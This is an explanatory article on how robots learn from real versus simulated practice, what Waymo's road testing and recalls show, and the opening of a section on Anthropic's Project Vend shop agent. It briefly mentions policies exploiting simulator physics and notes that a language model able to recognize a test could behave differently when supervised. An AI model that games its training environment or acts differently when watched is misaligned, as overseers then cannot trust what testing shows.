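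In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 16 robots to train one policy for eight jobs at once, including restocking shelves, making cocktails and brewing tea. The policy kept updating while the robots worked. After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours of data, its average score was 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.76 for training on demonstrations alone. The researchers' versions of RECAP and of a DAgger variant each scored 0.85. On the four longest jobs, raters gave half credit for a step that needed a second try, so these scores are not all plain success rates.

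### What practice costs

A simulator can reset itself instantly, but a person has to reset a real task, for example by unfolding a shirt. During the 96-robot run, only about 65 robots were working at any one time. Breakdowns took up 1.3% of the fleet's time, and pauses for resets were far more common. The whole fleet also stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch.

Training also depends on someone judging correctly whether each attempt succeeded. Amin and colleagues had raters judge several aspects of quality and combined their answers into one label. If a rater overlooks a seam that the robot tore while folding quickly, the attempt gets full marks, and the value function will learn to predict good results from rough handling.

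Real practice can't run faster than real time. The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in 660 robot-hours, which would take a single robot about 27 days of nonstop work. Machines also break. The fleet had 30 faults in a day, nine of which began in hardware such as joints, batteries and sensors. The longest hardware fault lasted 72 minutes. These nine faults may have come from ordinary wear rather than reckless experiments, but a robot that tries things at random can damage itself or its surroundings. Wang and colleagues list the lack of any explicit model of safety as a limitation of their method.

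One way to make wild movements less likely is to limit exploration. With RECAP, the robot tries only small variations on what its policy already does, plus whatever operators show it. This also makes the robot unlikely to discover a quite different and better way to fold a shirt.

A robot can also learn with a person correcting it as it practices. HIL-SERL, which Luo and colleagues published in 2025, is a well-known example of this approach, called *human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning*. The robot starts with a few demonstrations, then practices while a person takes over when necessary. The algorithm learns from the demonstrations, the corrections and the robot's own attempts together. The corrections take the robot through parts of a job that it would rarely get right by chance, so it reaches the reward sooner. According to Wang and colleagues, methods of this kind can master difficult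 manipulation quickly, but they train a separate policy from scratch for each job, whereas RECAP starts from a large general model.

Watching every robot takes a lot of attention. *Value as Memory* (2026) lists several systems that share operators among robots or call for one only when necessary. In one of these, *ARMADA* (2025), the robots detect their own failures and alert an operator. After two rounds of retraining, ARMADA's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, an earlier system. ARMADA needed more help than Sirius at the start, so it had more room to improve.

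### How further training can erase a skill

Engineers can avoid many of a robot's early mistakes by training its policy in simulation first, then continuing the training on the real robot. If they do this carelessly, the further training can destroy what the policy learned in simulation. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in more than 100 real training runs with a robot arm that lifts a cube, a four-legged robot that follows joystick commands, and a small race car that parks at speed.

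Their learning algorithm has two parts, a *critic* and a policy. The critic estimates how much reward each action will lead to, much as a value function does for each situation, and the policy shifts towards the actions the critic rates highest. A critic trained in simulation is wrong about some real actions. Suppose it overrates braking late because the simulated tires grip better than real ones. The policy then brakes later, the car slides into positions that were rare in training, and the critic is even less accurate there. Those worse estimates lead to worse driving, a cycle the researchers call a "downward spiral".

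Their analysis limits how far the critic's error can distort one update of the policy:

distortion ≤ β × c × q^M × e

Here e is the critic's initial error, q is the largest share of that error that can remain after one critic update, and M is the number of critic updates before each policy update. The policy's learning rate is β, and c measures how strongly the policy reacts to errors in the critic. If q is 0.9 (an illustrative figure), one critic update can leave 90% of the error in place, but 20 updates leave at most about 12%. The formula is approximate and holds only near the point where the critic's estimates settle, but it suggests updating the critic several times before each policy update.

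That worked on all three robots. The researchers updated the policy once for every 20 critic updates and gave it a lower learning rate. When they updated both together at the same rate, training became unstable and performance did not improve.

Old data helped too. The researchers began with an even mix of old and new experience and gradually phased out the old. If the old data isn't available, engineers can run the unchanged policy for a few episodes to collect some data before training resumes. The four-legged robot and the car performed much worse without this warm start, although the arm managed without it. With the full method, the arm went from often missing its grip to succeeding almost every time in about ten minutes, including the time for resets, which a person still had to do.

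RECAP has a simpler safeguard against drift. In each round, engineers train the original pre-trained model on all the task data collected so far, instead of continuing from the latest version.

### How much of this is judgment?

These robots mostly learned motor skills. They got better and faster at gripping, aligning, folding and recovering. A few cases involve more of a decision. For example, flattened boxes sometimes stick together, and the factory robot has to notice that it has picked up several and put the extras back. But these cases have a right answer that a rater can check.

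All of these methods need somebody to say whether an attempt succeeded, which is the hard part of training judgment. Suppose a child grabs the sleeve of a shirt that the robot is folding. RECAP's reward subtracts 50 points for every second, whether the robot is working or waiting. The robot could still learn to wait if its training included enough children who eventually let go, and if raters marked pulling the shirt away as a failure. But Amin and colleagues counted a T-shirt attempt as a success if the shirt was folded and stacked in the right corner of the table within 200 seconds, so a robot that yanked the sleeve out of the child's hand and finished on time would have succeeded.

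## Does real experience teach more than a good simulator?

Practice on real robots is slow and laborious, so it is worth doing only if it teaches something that faster, easier practice doesn't. Roboticists have argued for years about whether it does. In 2026, two teams tested this directly by giving copies of one policy different kinds of practice.

### Levine's argument against substitutes

Sergey Levine is a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, the company that developed RECAP. In his essay *Sporks of AGI* he argues that robots cannot get by on *surrogate data*, meaning data that stands in for a robot's own experience. Simulations are one kind, and videos of people and recordings from hand-held grippers are others. The argument goes roughly like this:

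1. Every surrogate differs from the robot's real situation, so engineers have to decide what corresponds to what. If a robot is to learn from a video of someone folding a shirt, they must decide how ten fingers map onto two grippers.
2. The robot can only use behavior that works in both settings.
3. As models become more capable, they get better at telling the surrogate from the real thing. They can then learn one behavior for each, and less carries over.
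4. Engineers can hide the differences from the model, but this also removes information that it needs in order to generalize.
5. Surrogate data can therefore supplement real data but cannot replace it.

The claim about capable models is the most striking, because it implies that simulation alone will become less useful as models improve.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Levine responded to the objection that pilots learn a lot in simulators. He said that a pilot wants to fly the real airplane and knows she will one day be responsible for a few hundred passengers. A model has no such goal, so the simulator is just one more thing to master, as it is for someone playing a flying game on a computer.

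Levine added that experience a system creates for itself cannot teach it more about the world, although it does allow the system to rehearse. Information theory has a result of this kind, called the data processing inequality. Let W be the facts about the world, D everything that went into a simulator (recordings and engineers' knowledge alike), and S the experience a robot gets inside it. If S depends on W only through D, then

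I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I(X; Y) measures how much Y reveals about X. If nobody recorded or thought of the fact that damp cotton sticks to itself, no amount of simulated folding will reveal it.

But having information is different from being able to use it. The rules of chess contain all the information needed to work out the best move, yet people who know the rules still have to practice. Similarly, training in a simulator can greatly improve a policy even if the simulator contains no new information.

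Levine still sees a use for surrogates. He told Brian Heater (2026), in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, that he sees nothing wrong with other data sources, but that they will get developers further when added to models already trained on lots of real data. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Levine, found some support for this order. They trained models on robot data of increasing variety, then fine-tuned them with and without videos of people. In tests on situations that appeared only in the videos, the videos helped only once the robot data was varied enough. This seems to conflict with the idea that better models get less out of surrogates, because here the better-trained models got more.

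### The case for simulation

One reader of Levine's essay called its argument a tautology, since the best thing to train on is obviously the real thing, and thought it more useful to ask how much of the real thing a learner needs. This reader pointed out that a tennis player can get pretty good through drills before facing strong opponents. Another reader suspected that simulators could improve faster than models learn to distinguish them from reality. Levine replied that quite a few people had found the essay obvious, with about half thinking it obviously right and half obviously wrong.

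Besides offering scale and safety, simulation lets engineers stage the same rare accident as often as they like. According to the RAI Institute, a robotics research organization, simulation works best for training a base model that developers then refine with closely matched data. Simulating flexible objects and rapidly changing contacts is harder.

The roboticist Eric Jang (2021) changed his mind about simulation after three years on a project that mostly avoided it. He had originally chosen to work in the real world for practical reasons. A real room gets messy by itself, whereas someone has to program the mess into a simulation. A team that wants its robot to handle a Rubik's Cube can buy a cube, but simulating one that twists properly can take weeks. If a robot trains where it will work, the team also doesn't have to worry about whether the training setting matches the real one.

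It was mainly the cost of testing, rather than training, that changed his mind. Once a robot can do hundreds of things, its developers need to find out whether each change makes it better. If the success rate is *p* and they run *N* trials, the standard error of their estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

At a 50% success rate, 5,000 trials give a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way. A team that improves its robot one point at a time would therefore need thousands of real trials to detect each improvement. Jang expected developers to rely more on simulators for this, including world models.

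*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) supports him. Over about 1,500 test runs, success in purpose-built simulators correlated strongly with success on real robots. However, the policies had trained on real data, so they could not have learned to exploit the simulators' errors.

### Practice inside a predicted video

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *WEVO*, compared three ways of improving a policy for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The robot had to walk to a table and put a bottle in a box, carry a bottle to a basket on the floor, and move a basket with both hands. For each task, the researchers went through these steps:

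1. They rebuilt the room in a simulator, generated 200 demonstrations with scripted movements, and trained a starting policy on them.
2. They ran this policy on the real robot until they had 10 successes and 10 failures, and discarded any extra failures.
3. They trained a video world model on simulated data and these 20 real runs.
4. They let the policy practice in the world model for 15 rounds of 32 attempts, updating it after each round.

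A physics program still computed how the robot's body would move. The world model predicted the video from the robot's camera, including what happened to the bottle. Another network estimated from the predicted video how much of the task the robot had completed, and the reward was the increase in that estimate.

| Further training | Bottle into box | Bottle into floor basket | Basket onto table | Average |
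|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 10% | 23.3% |
| Practice in the ordinary simulator | 30% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the 20 real runs | 60% | 45% | 40% | 48.3% |
| Practice in the world model | 85% | 75% | 65% | 75.0% |

Each task result comes from 20 trials on the real robot. Training in the ordinary simulator made the policy worse, even though the starting policy had learned from demonstrations in that simulator. Chen and colleagues think reinforcement learning exploited the remaining differences between the simulated images and those from the real camera.

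In the third method, which they call "real robot RL", the algorithm reused the same 20 recorded runs that had helped train the world model. Despite what the name may suggest, the robot did not go on practicing, while the policy in the world model got 480 new attempts. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using scarce real data. It doesn't show how well the robot would have done after 480 more attempts in the real room.

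Another test suggests that collecting new attempts after each update mattered a lot. When the researchers instead had the starting policy generate all 480 attempts in the world model at once and trained on that fixed set, success averaged 58.3%, or 16.7 points lower. That difference is more than half of the world model's lead over the 20 real runs. DAgger is based on the same idea, that a learner needs to see the situations its current policy gets it into.

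The researchers built the world model on DreamDojo, an existing model already trained on other real data, recorded from Unitree G1 robots, so some of the world model's advantage may come from that data. They also trained each method only once per task, so luck in training could have affected the results.

The ordinary simulator was also misleading as a test. The policy that practiced in the world model improved on the real robot, but its success rate in the ordinary simulator stayed nearly level on the two bottle tasks and fell on the basket task. A developer who relied on the simulator's scores would have rejected the better policy.

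### Choosing among movements the robot already knows

An ordinary simulator can still be useful if training is restricted in the right way. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) developed a method called SCORE and tested it on eight tasks for a robot hand, such as pinching a cube and screwing in a lightbulb. Average success on the real robot rose from 37.8% to 89.9% after further practice entirely in simulation.

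The paper illustrates the problem using a robot arm that has to reach a lightbulb. A barrier blocks the direct path in the real world but is missing from the simulator. The arm's original policy goes around the barrier, slowly and sometimes inaccurately. An algorithm that can choose any movement learns in simulation to go straight for the bulb, so the real arm hits the barrier.

Engineers often deal with this by penalizing a policy for behaving differently from the original. The policy can still learn to hit the barrier if the penalty is weak, but a strong penalty also makes it keep the slow and inaccurate movements, because they make up much of what the original does.

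SCORE instead confines the new policy to the *support* of the original one, which is the set of actions the original could produce in a given situation, however rarely:

maximize J_sim(π) subject to supp(π) ⊆ supp(π_base)

Here J_sim(π) is the average total reward in the simulator and π_base is the original policy. Suppose the original policy takes a long way around the barrier 80% of the time, takes a short way around 15% of the time, misses the bulb 5% of the time, and never goes straight through. The new policy is allowed to take the short way every time, but not to go straight through, however well that scores in the simulator.

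The original policy turns an observation and a random input, *z*, into an action. Yu and colleagues left that policy unchanged and trained a second one to choose *z*. Their best version also adds a small correction to each action, so it is slightly less constrained by the original policy. A version without the correction averaged 79.2%.

Unconstrained reinforcement learning averaged 61.8% success in simulation but only 17.8% on the real robot, less than half the success rate of the policy it started from. When pushing a ball into a goal, it learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball in a way that depended on the simulator's physics. It succeeded 91.1% of the time in simulation but 20% in reality. SCORE succeeded 50.4% of the time in simulation and 60% in reality.

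The constraint works because the original policies had learned from real data. People had given 890 demonstrations on the real robot, between 90 and 170 for each task. In the barrier example, the arm goes around the barrier because its original policy was learned with a barrier present, not because of anything in the simulator.

The demonstrations also limited what simulation could improve. Yu and colleagues trained two cube-pinching policies on 70 good demonstrations each, plus 40 more that differed between the two. When the extra 40 were also good grasps, SCORE reached 40%. When they showed the operator missing, dropping or disturbing the cube and then recovering, SCORE reached 100%. The recoveries alone had not improved the original policy, but they gave SCORE more to choose from.

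The researchers saw a similar result when they tested a new skill, picking up a carrot. A policy trained on bottles occasionally pinched the bottle's neck, and with practice in simulation it learned to pick up the carrot 67% of the time. A policy trained on cups had no pinching movement to build on, and it failed.

SCORE also shows how simulation can help with rare failures. As the policy improved at grasping bottles and cubes in simulation, it seldom failed and began to lose its ability to recover. The researchers therefore moved the object at random after the hand touched it. The real-world success rate was 100% with these staged failures and 95% without them. The difference was small because the robot usually got a good grip on its first try.

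Yu and colleagues did not test further practice on the real robot, so their results show how much simulation can add to real data, but not whether it works better than real practice. The real tests were also small, with 8 to 24 trials per task.

### A more accurate copy of the scene

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared simulation with real practice in *Real2Worlds2Real*. They used an AI agent, powered by GPT-6 Astra, that builds a simulation of a scene from images or video, tests it and corrects its errors. For each of five tasks, the researchers trained a policy on 60 real demonstrations. They then used reinforcement learning to train corrections to the policy, either on the real robot or in a simulation, with equal amounts of data.

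| Task | Demonstrations only | Practice on the real robot | Practice in the agent's simulation | Practice in SimFoundry's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 66.7% | 86.7% | 100.0% | 73.3% |
| Stacking cups | 53.3% | 96.7% | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| Fitting a gear | 43.3% | 86.7% | 93.3% | 40.0% |
| Taking out a tissue and wiping | 46.7% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 46.7% |
| Tightening a bottle cap | 53.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 56.7% |

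Training in the agent's simulation worked at least as well as real practice on every task. With 30 trials per task, simulation led to 137 successes out of 150 and real practice to 127, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a tie would be a good result for simulation, which is much easier to scale up. Gu and colleagues think it helped that the simulated data covered a wider range of object positions than the same amount of real data.

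The quality of the simulation mattered more than the fact that it was a simulation. SimFoundry, an earlier system that also builds simulations from video, left the teeth off the gears and put their shafts the wrong distance apart. Practicing in its simulation made the robot no better at fitting real gears.

Real recordings can also improve the simulator. When recordings of moving objects are available, the agent adjusts properties such as friction until the simulated motion matches the recorded motion. In a separate test, its estimates of physical properties were off by 4.2% on average, compared with 25% for handbook values from a language model.

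These tasks mostly involve rigid parts, which are easier to simulate than clothes. The researchers also trained a policy to fold clothes, but they tested it only in simulation. It succeeded 83% of the time with garments it had trained on and 55% of the time with unfamiliar ones. Training and testing used the same simulated physics, so the physics could not have caused that drop. A laundry robot trained this way would face the reality gap in addition to the drop on unfamiliar garments.

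### When a cleaner world teaches better

Training conditions don't always have to match the conditions of use. Serena Bono and colleagues at MIT found that agents trained in noise-free versions of games such as Pac-Man sometimes did better in noisy versions than agents trained with the noise. One plausible reason is that noise makes the underlying rules harder to learn.

This suggests that practice need not always reproduce the disorder of the real world, but it doesn't show that a robot can learn everything in a tidy simulator. Pac-Man is mostly the same game with or without noise, so an agent that trains without noise still learns most of the right rules, whereas a simulator that leaves out a barrier teaches wrong ones. Random noise is also a poor substitute for people. A child who grabs a sleeve usually has a reason, and what she does next depends on how the robot responds.

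### Data, practice and the final test

Real experience can supply data, give a system practice, and test what it has learned. The 2026 experiments give different answers for each.

All three teams used real data, but they needed surprisingly little for each task: 20 runs for the humanoid, 60 demonstrations for the gear and peg tasks, and about 100 for the robot hand. Much of the data's value came from failures and recoveries, which developers can record once and reuse in simulation.

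Live practice was easier to replace. When real data was scarce, practice in a world model worked better than repeated training on the same recordings, and an accurate simulation at least matched an equal amount of real practice. Neither comparison involved practice on the scale of the 96-robot fleet. A fleet working in many homes could also record events that no one would think to simulate. Developers could train a better world model on those recordings, so large-scale real practice and simulation may work best together.

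The final test of a policy still has to be on real hardware, because its score in the simulator where it trained can't show whether it has mastered the task. In simulation, SCORE and unconstrained reinforcement learning both succeeded at screwing in a lightbulb more than 99% of the time. On the real robot, SCORE succeeded in every trial, while unconstrained learning succeeded in only 37.5%.

These tasks required little judgment. Levine told Heater that as robots' motor skills improve, making the right decisions during long jobs is becoming the harder problem. A robot that Physical Intelligence was testing in a kitchen washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, picked it up and put it away without washing it again. A more accurate simulation of the fall, or practice in a real kitchen, would have helped only if the reward treated the plate as dirty. But in a real kitchen, someone who has to eat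 off the plate may notice and object.

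## What has road testing of self-driving cars shown?

Developers have tested self-driving cars in the real world for longer, and over far more miles, than any household robot. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen American cities. The company says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Outsiders can check much of what happened on those drives because American regulators publish crash reports and recalls.

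Most of this evidence concerns testing. Engineers study what went wrong, change the software and send the new version to the whole fleet. The cars don't retrain themselves as they drive.

### Four kinds of driving

Simulated miles are the cheapest. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) reported billions of simulated miles and nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads.

In silent running, which carmakers often call *shadow mode*, the computer flags any moment when its choice differs from the human driver's by more than a set amount:

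flag if d(a_human, π(o)) > threshold

Here d measures the difference between the human's action and the policy's, such as the distance in feet between their planned paths. Someone then has to decide which action was better, since the human may have been careless.

During supervised miles, the software drives while a trained safety driver sits behind the wheel and can brake or steer at any moment. Driverless service has no safety driver, although the car can still send a question to a remote worker in uncertain situations.

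A company repeats these stages many times. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how Waymo expands through closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads. Waymo also evaluates each new software version before release, because a good record with the old version doesn't guarantee that the new one is safe.

### From one intervention to a software change

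Suppose a safety driver brakes because the car is steering between two traffic cones into a closed lane. Engineers can turn that moment into a software change:

1. The car saves its sensor recordings, the path it had planned and what the safety driver did.
2. Engineers replay the event in a simulator without the intervention, to see whether the car would really have entered the lane.
3. They generate variants with different traffic, cone spacing, light and weather.
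4. They retrain part of the system or change how it ranks its aims, then run the new version on the variants and on older cases.
5. They release the new version to a few cars, then to the rest.

The replay in step 2 matters because safety drivers often take over when there would have been no collision anyway. In 2020, Schwall and colleagues at Waymo published such an analysis of 6.1 million miles in Arizona, nearly all driven with a safety driver. The cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and simulation predicted 29 more if the safety drivers had not taken over.

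Step 3 turns a single event into 120 tests by combining five speeds, six cone spacings and four kinds of weather. But if the car behaves differently in the replay, the other drivers should too, and the recording doesn't include those reactions. Engineers have to simulate them, which brings back the problem of unrealistic simulated people.

Waymo's newest simulator is a world model that generates camera images and lidar readings. It is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. Engineers can change the car's route from a recorded drive, rearrange the traffic, or add fog with a text prompt. A simulator that only reconstructs recorded scenes breaks down when the car strays too far from the original route, because no sensor captured the view from there. The world model fills in that view using what Genie 3 learned from a huge collection of videos. Levine's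 argument that simulation adds no new information therefore has less force here, since the videos contain things that Waymo's cars never encountered. However, Waymo's announcement consists of demonstrations and gives no figures for how well performance in the model predicts performance on the road.

### What the crash figures show

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance:

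expected crashes = human crashes per million miles × millions of miles Waymo drove

Waymo's cars had three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone over 271.3 million miles. At the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, there would have been about 57, or 58 using the unrounded rate.

| Kind of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
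| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals assume that crashes are independent random events (a Poisson distribution) and that human crash rates are exact, so they do not account for any error in the comparison with human drivers.

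The human rates come from police records in the areas where Waymo operates, weighted towards the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates in the other two rows, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used the same general approach in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles.

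The percentages depend heavily on the human crash rate in each city. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90% below the human rate in San Francisco but only 65% below it in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates in the two cities were fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, while the human rates were 6.71 and 2.49.

Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* examined 45 major Waymo crashes and attributed most of them to human error. The crash most clearly attributable to Waymo happened when a front wheel came off.

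The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car or the car was legally parked. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it has driven too few miles. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the figures compare Waymo with typical drivers rather than careful ones. Quartz (2026) noted that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance.

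Even with these exclusions, the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less on city streets is strong. But none of these counts includes cases where a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting a child.

### Conflicts between two reasonable aims

In September 2025 Waymo's cars began to stop for school buses and then drive on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. One car in Georgia drove around the front of a bus and passed close to students getting off, according to NHTSA's *Investigation PE25013*. Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The fault appeared only when a new version changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, which led some cars to calculate that they were in the bus's way and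 move.

A similar conflict led some Waymo cars to drive between the cones into freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026. They gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, according to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Other cars failed to recognize the zones. In February 2026, Waymo had shown its world model generating a flooded street with furniture floating in it. In San Antonio that April, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept the car away, according to The Washington Times (2026).

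Of all the evidence from physical machines so far, these cases come closest to failures of judgment. The car in the flood had detected the water, and the cars at the school buses had already slowed or stopped, but they gave priority to the wrong consideration. Waymo's billions of simulated miles had not prevented these errors, and real traffic exposed them. Once engineers understood each conflict, though, they could specify which consideration should come first, so the fix for the school buses is closer to a new rule than to better judgment.

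### Problems that appear only with a large fleet

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, affecting some 130,000 residents, according to Reuters' *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the answers were late, and waiting cars added to the gridlock. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these confirmations early on as a precaution, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

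Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that remote workers can answer 60 requests a minute and the cars send 90. The queue grows by 30 a minute, so after 20 minutes 600 cars are waiting and the next one will wait ten minutes. At 50 requests a minute there would be hardly any queue, so a trial with a few dozen cars would never reveal the problem.

The stalled cars also got in each other's way. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

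Another problem of scale is that cars running the same software may well make the same mistake on the same day when they face the same signs, which five randomly chosen human drivers would be unlikely to do. Five Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix on April 19, 2026, and seven entered closed lanes around San Francisco on May 18. If crashes clustered in this way, the intervals in the table above would be too narrow.

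### How quickly Waymo corrected the faults

| Fault | First known case | First measure | Software fix | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | September 22, 2025 | Decision to fix, October 30 | Sent to all cars November 5–17 | More cases; new federal inquiry in November 2026 |
| Waiting for confirmation in a power cut | December 20, 2025 | Service paused that evening | Announced three days later | Outside calls for stricter rules |
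| Driving into floodwater | April 20, 2026 | Driving restricted the same day | Still in development on May 6 | Recall of 3,791 vehicles |
| Entering freeway construction zones | April 11, 2026 | Freeway driving restricted from April, again in May | Sent to all cars June 16–29 | 11 more closed-lane cases in October and November |

Waymo could restrict its cars within hours and update all of them in about two weeks, but understanding a fault took longer. The first car received the school-bus fix 44 days after the first known case, and by then police had issued several of the eventual 12 citations.

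The fixes also didn't work as well as Waymo expected. Most of the reported school-bus cases came after the fix had reached every car, according to The Machine Record's summary of the federal regulator's inquiry, *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The repair was clearly incomplete, though the later cases don't prove it did nothing, since the fleet and the attention paid to it both grew. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo had declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

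Waymo resumed freeway service on June 25 with software meant to recognize construction zones better. Its cars entered closed lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, and three more did so on November 9, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Soon afterwards, another Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere. None of the 11 closed-lane cases caused a collision or an injury, but they suggest that engineers can learn from 13 earlier mistakes and still not prepare the software for every way a road crew might lay out its cones.

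Waymo still tests its cars on public streets, among people who have not volunteered to take part. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA, the federal regulator, opened *Investigation PE26001*. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and a careful driver has to judge how slowly to go in such conditions because the speed limit does not specify it.

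### When the people watching fail

A safety driver protects the public only while watching the road. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the street at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software changed its label for her several times, between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each new label erased the record of where she had been, so the software kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected the danger but delayed braking for one second, because Uber had built in a delay to prevent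 false alarms from causing violent stops.

The design relied on the safety driver to handle what the software couldn't, but she was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and it rarely checked the recordings it had of its safety drivers.

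A more reliable car can be harder to supervise, because few people can stay alert through long stretches when nothing goes wrong. If a car needs help once every 3,000 miles and averages 30 miles an hour, its safety driver watches it drive well for about 100 hours before she has to react within seconds.

Remote workers make mistakes too. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus.

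Public oversight also depends on companies reporting honestly. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then pulled over. That is usually the safe choice after a minor crash, but the pedestrian was under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet.

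California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise showed it a video the next day that ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had tried to play regulators the full video but had internet trouble, and that they had not mentioned the dragging aloud. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise's first written reports to federal regulators also left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

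Such omissions make it important that other people can see the cars. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing their stop arms, and a passing driver filmed the Waymo that tried to overtake the police. Far fewer outsiders would see a robot folding clothes in a private home.

### Why driving is an easier case

Driving is a narrow task. A taxi has to reach an address without hitting anything, and traffic law settles most of what it may do on the way. The school-bus and construction cases needed some judgment, but officials could say afterwards which choice was right. People often disagree about whether an assistant should have refused a customer's request.

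The results of driving are also easy to see. A collision happens within seconds of the mistake, and the car's sensors record both. A program that gives a shop bad financial advice may cause losses over months, and nobody may be able to trace them to one decision.

The cars also have no known reason to behave differently when people watch them. Training doesn't reward a driving policy for detecting whether a trip is supervised, and a policy that only plans a path through traffic has no goal that depends on its safety driver's opinion. Supervised miles are therefore fairly good evidence of how the cars will drive on similar roads without a safety driver. Supervised testing would be weaker evidence of how a language model will behave unsupervised if the model can recognize a test and reason about what its testers want to see.

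## What did putting AI to work in real shops and cafés show?

Running a shop leaves more to judgment than driving a taxi, because there is no equivalent of traffic law for deciding what to stock, when to open or whether to give a regular customer a discount. A bad decision may also take weeks to show up in the accounts. Since 2025 Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, has put language-model agents in charge of vending machines, a store, a café and several radio stations. These trials tested the agents rather than training them. When an agent did badly, people changed its instructions, its tools or the model behind it.

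### A fridge in an office

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Only part of its world was real:

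| Part of the business | What Claudius was dealing with |
|---|---|
| Customers | Real Anthropic employees, many of whom tried to make it misbehave |
| Goods and payments | Real |
| Web search | Real |
| Email | A tool that could not send real emails |
| Wholesaler | Andon Labs staff, without Claudius's knowledge |
| Restocking | Andon Labs staff, for an hourly fee |

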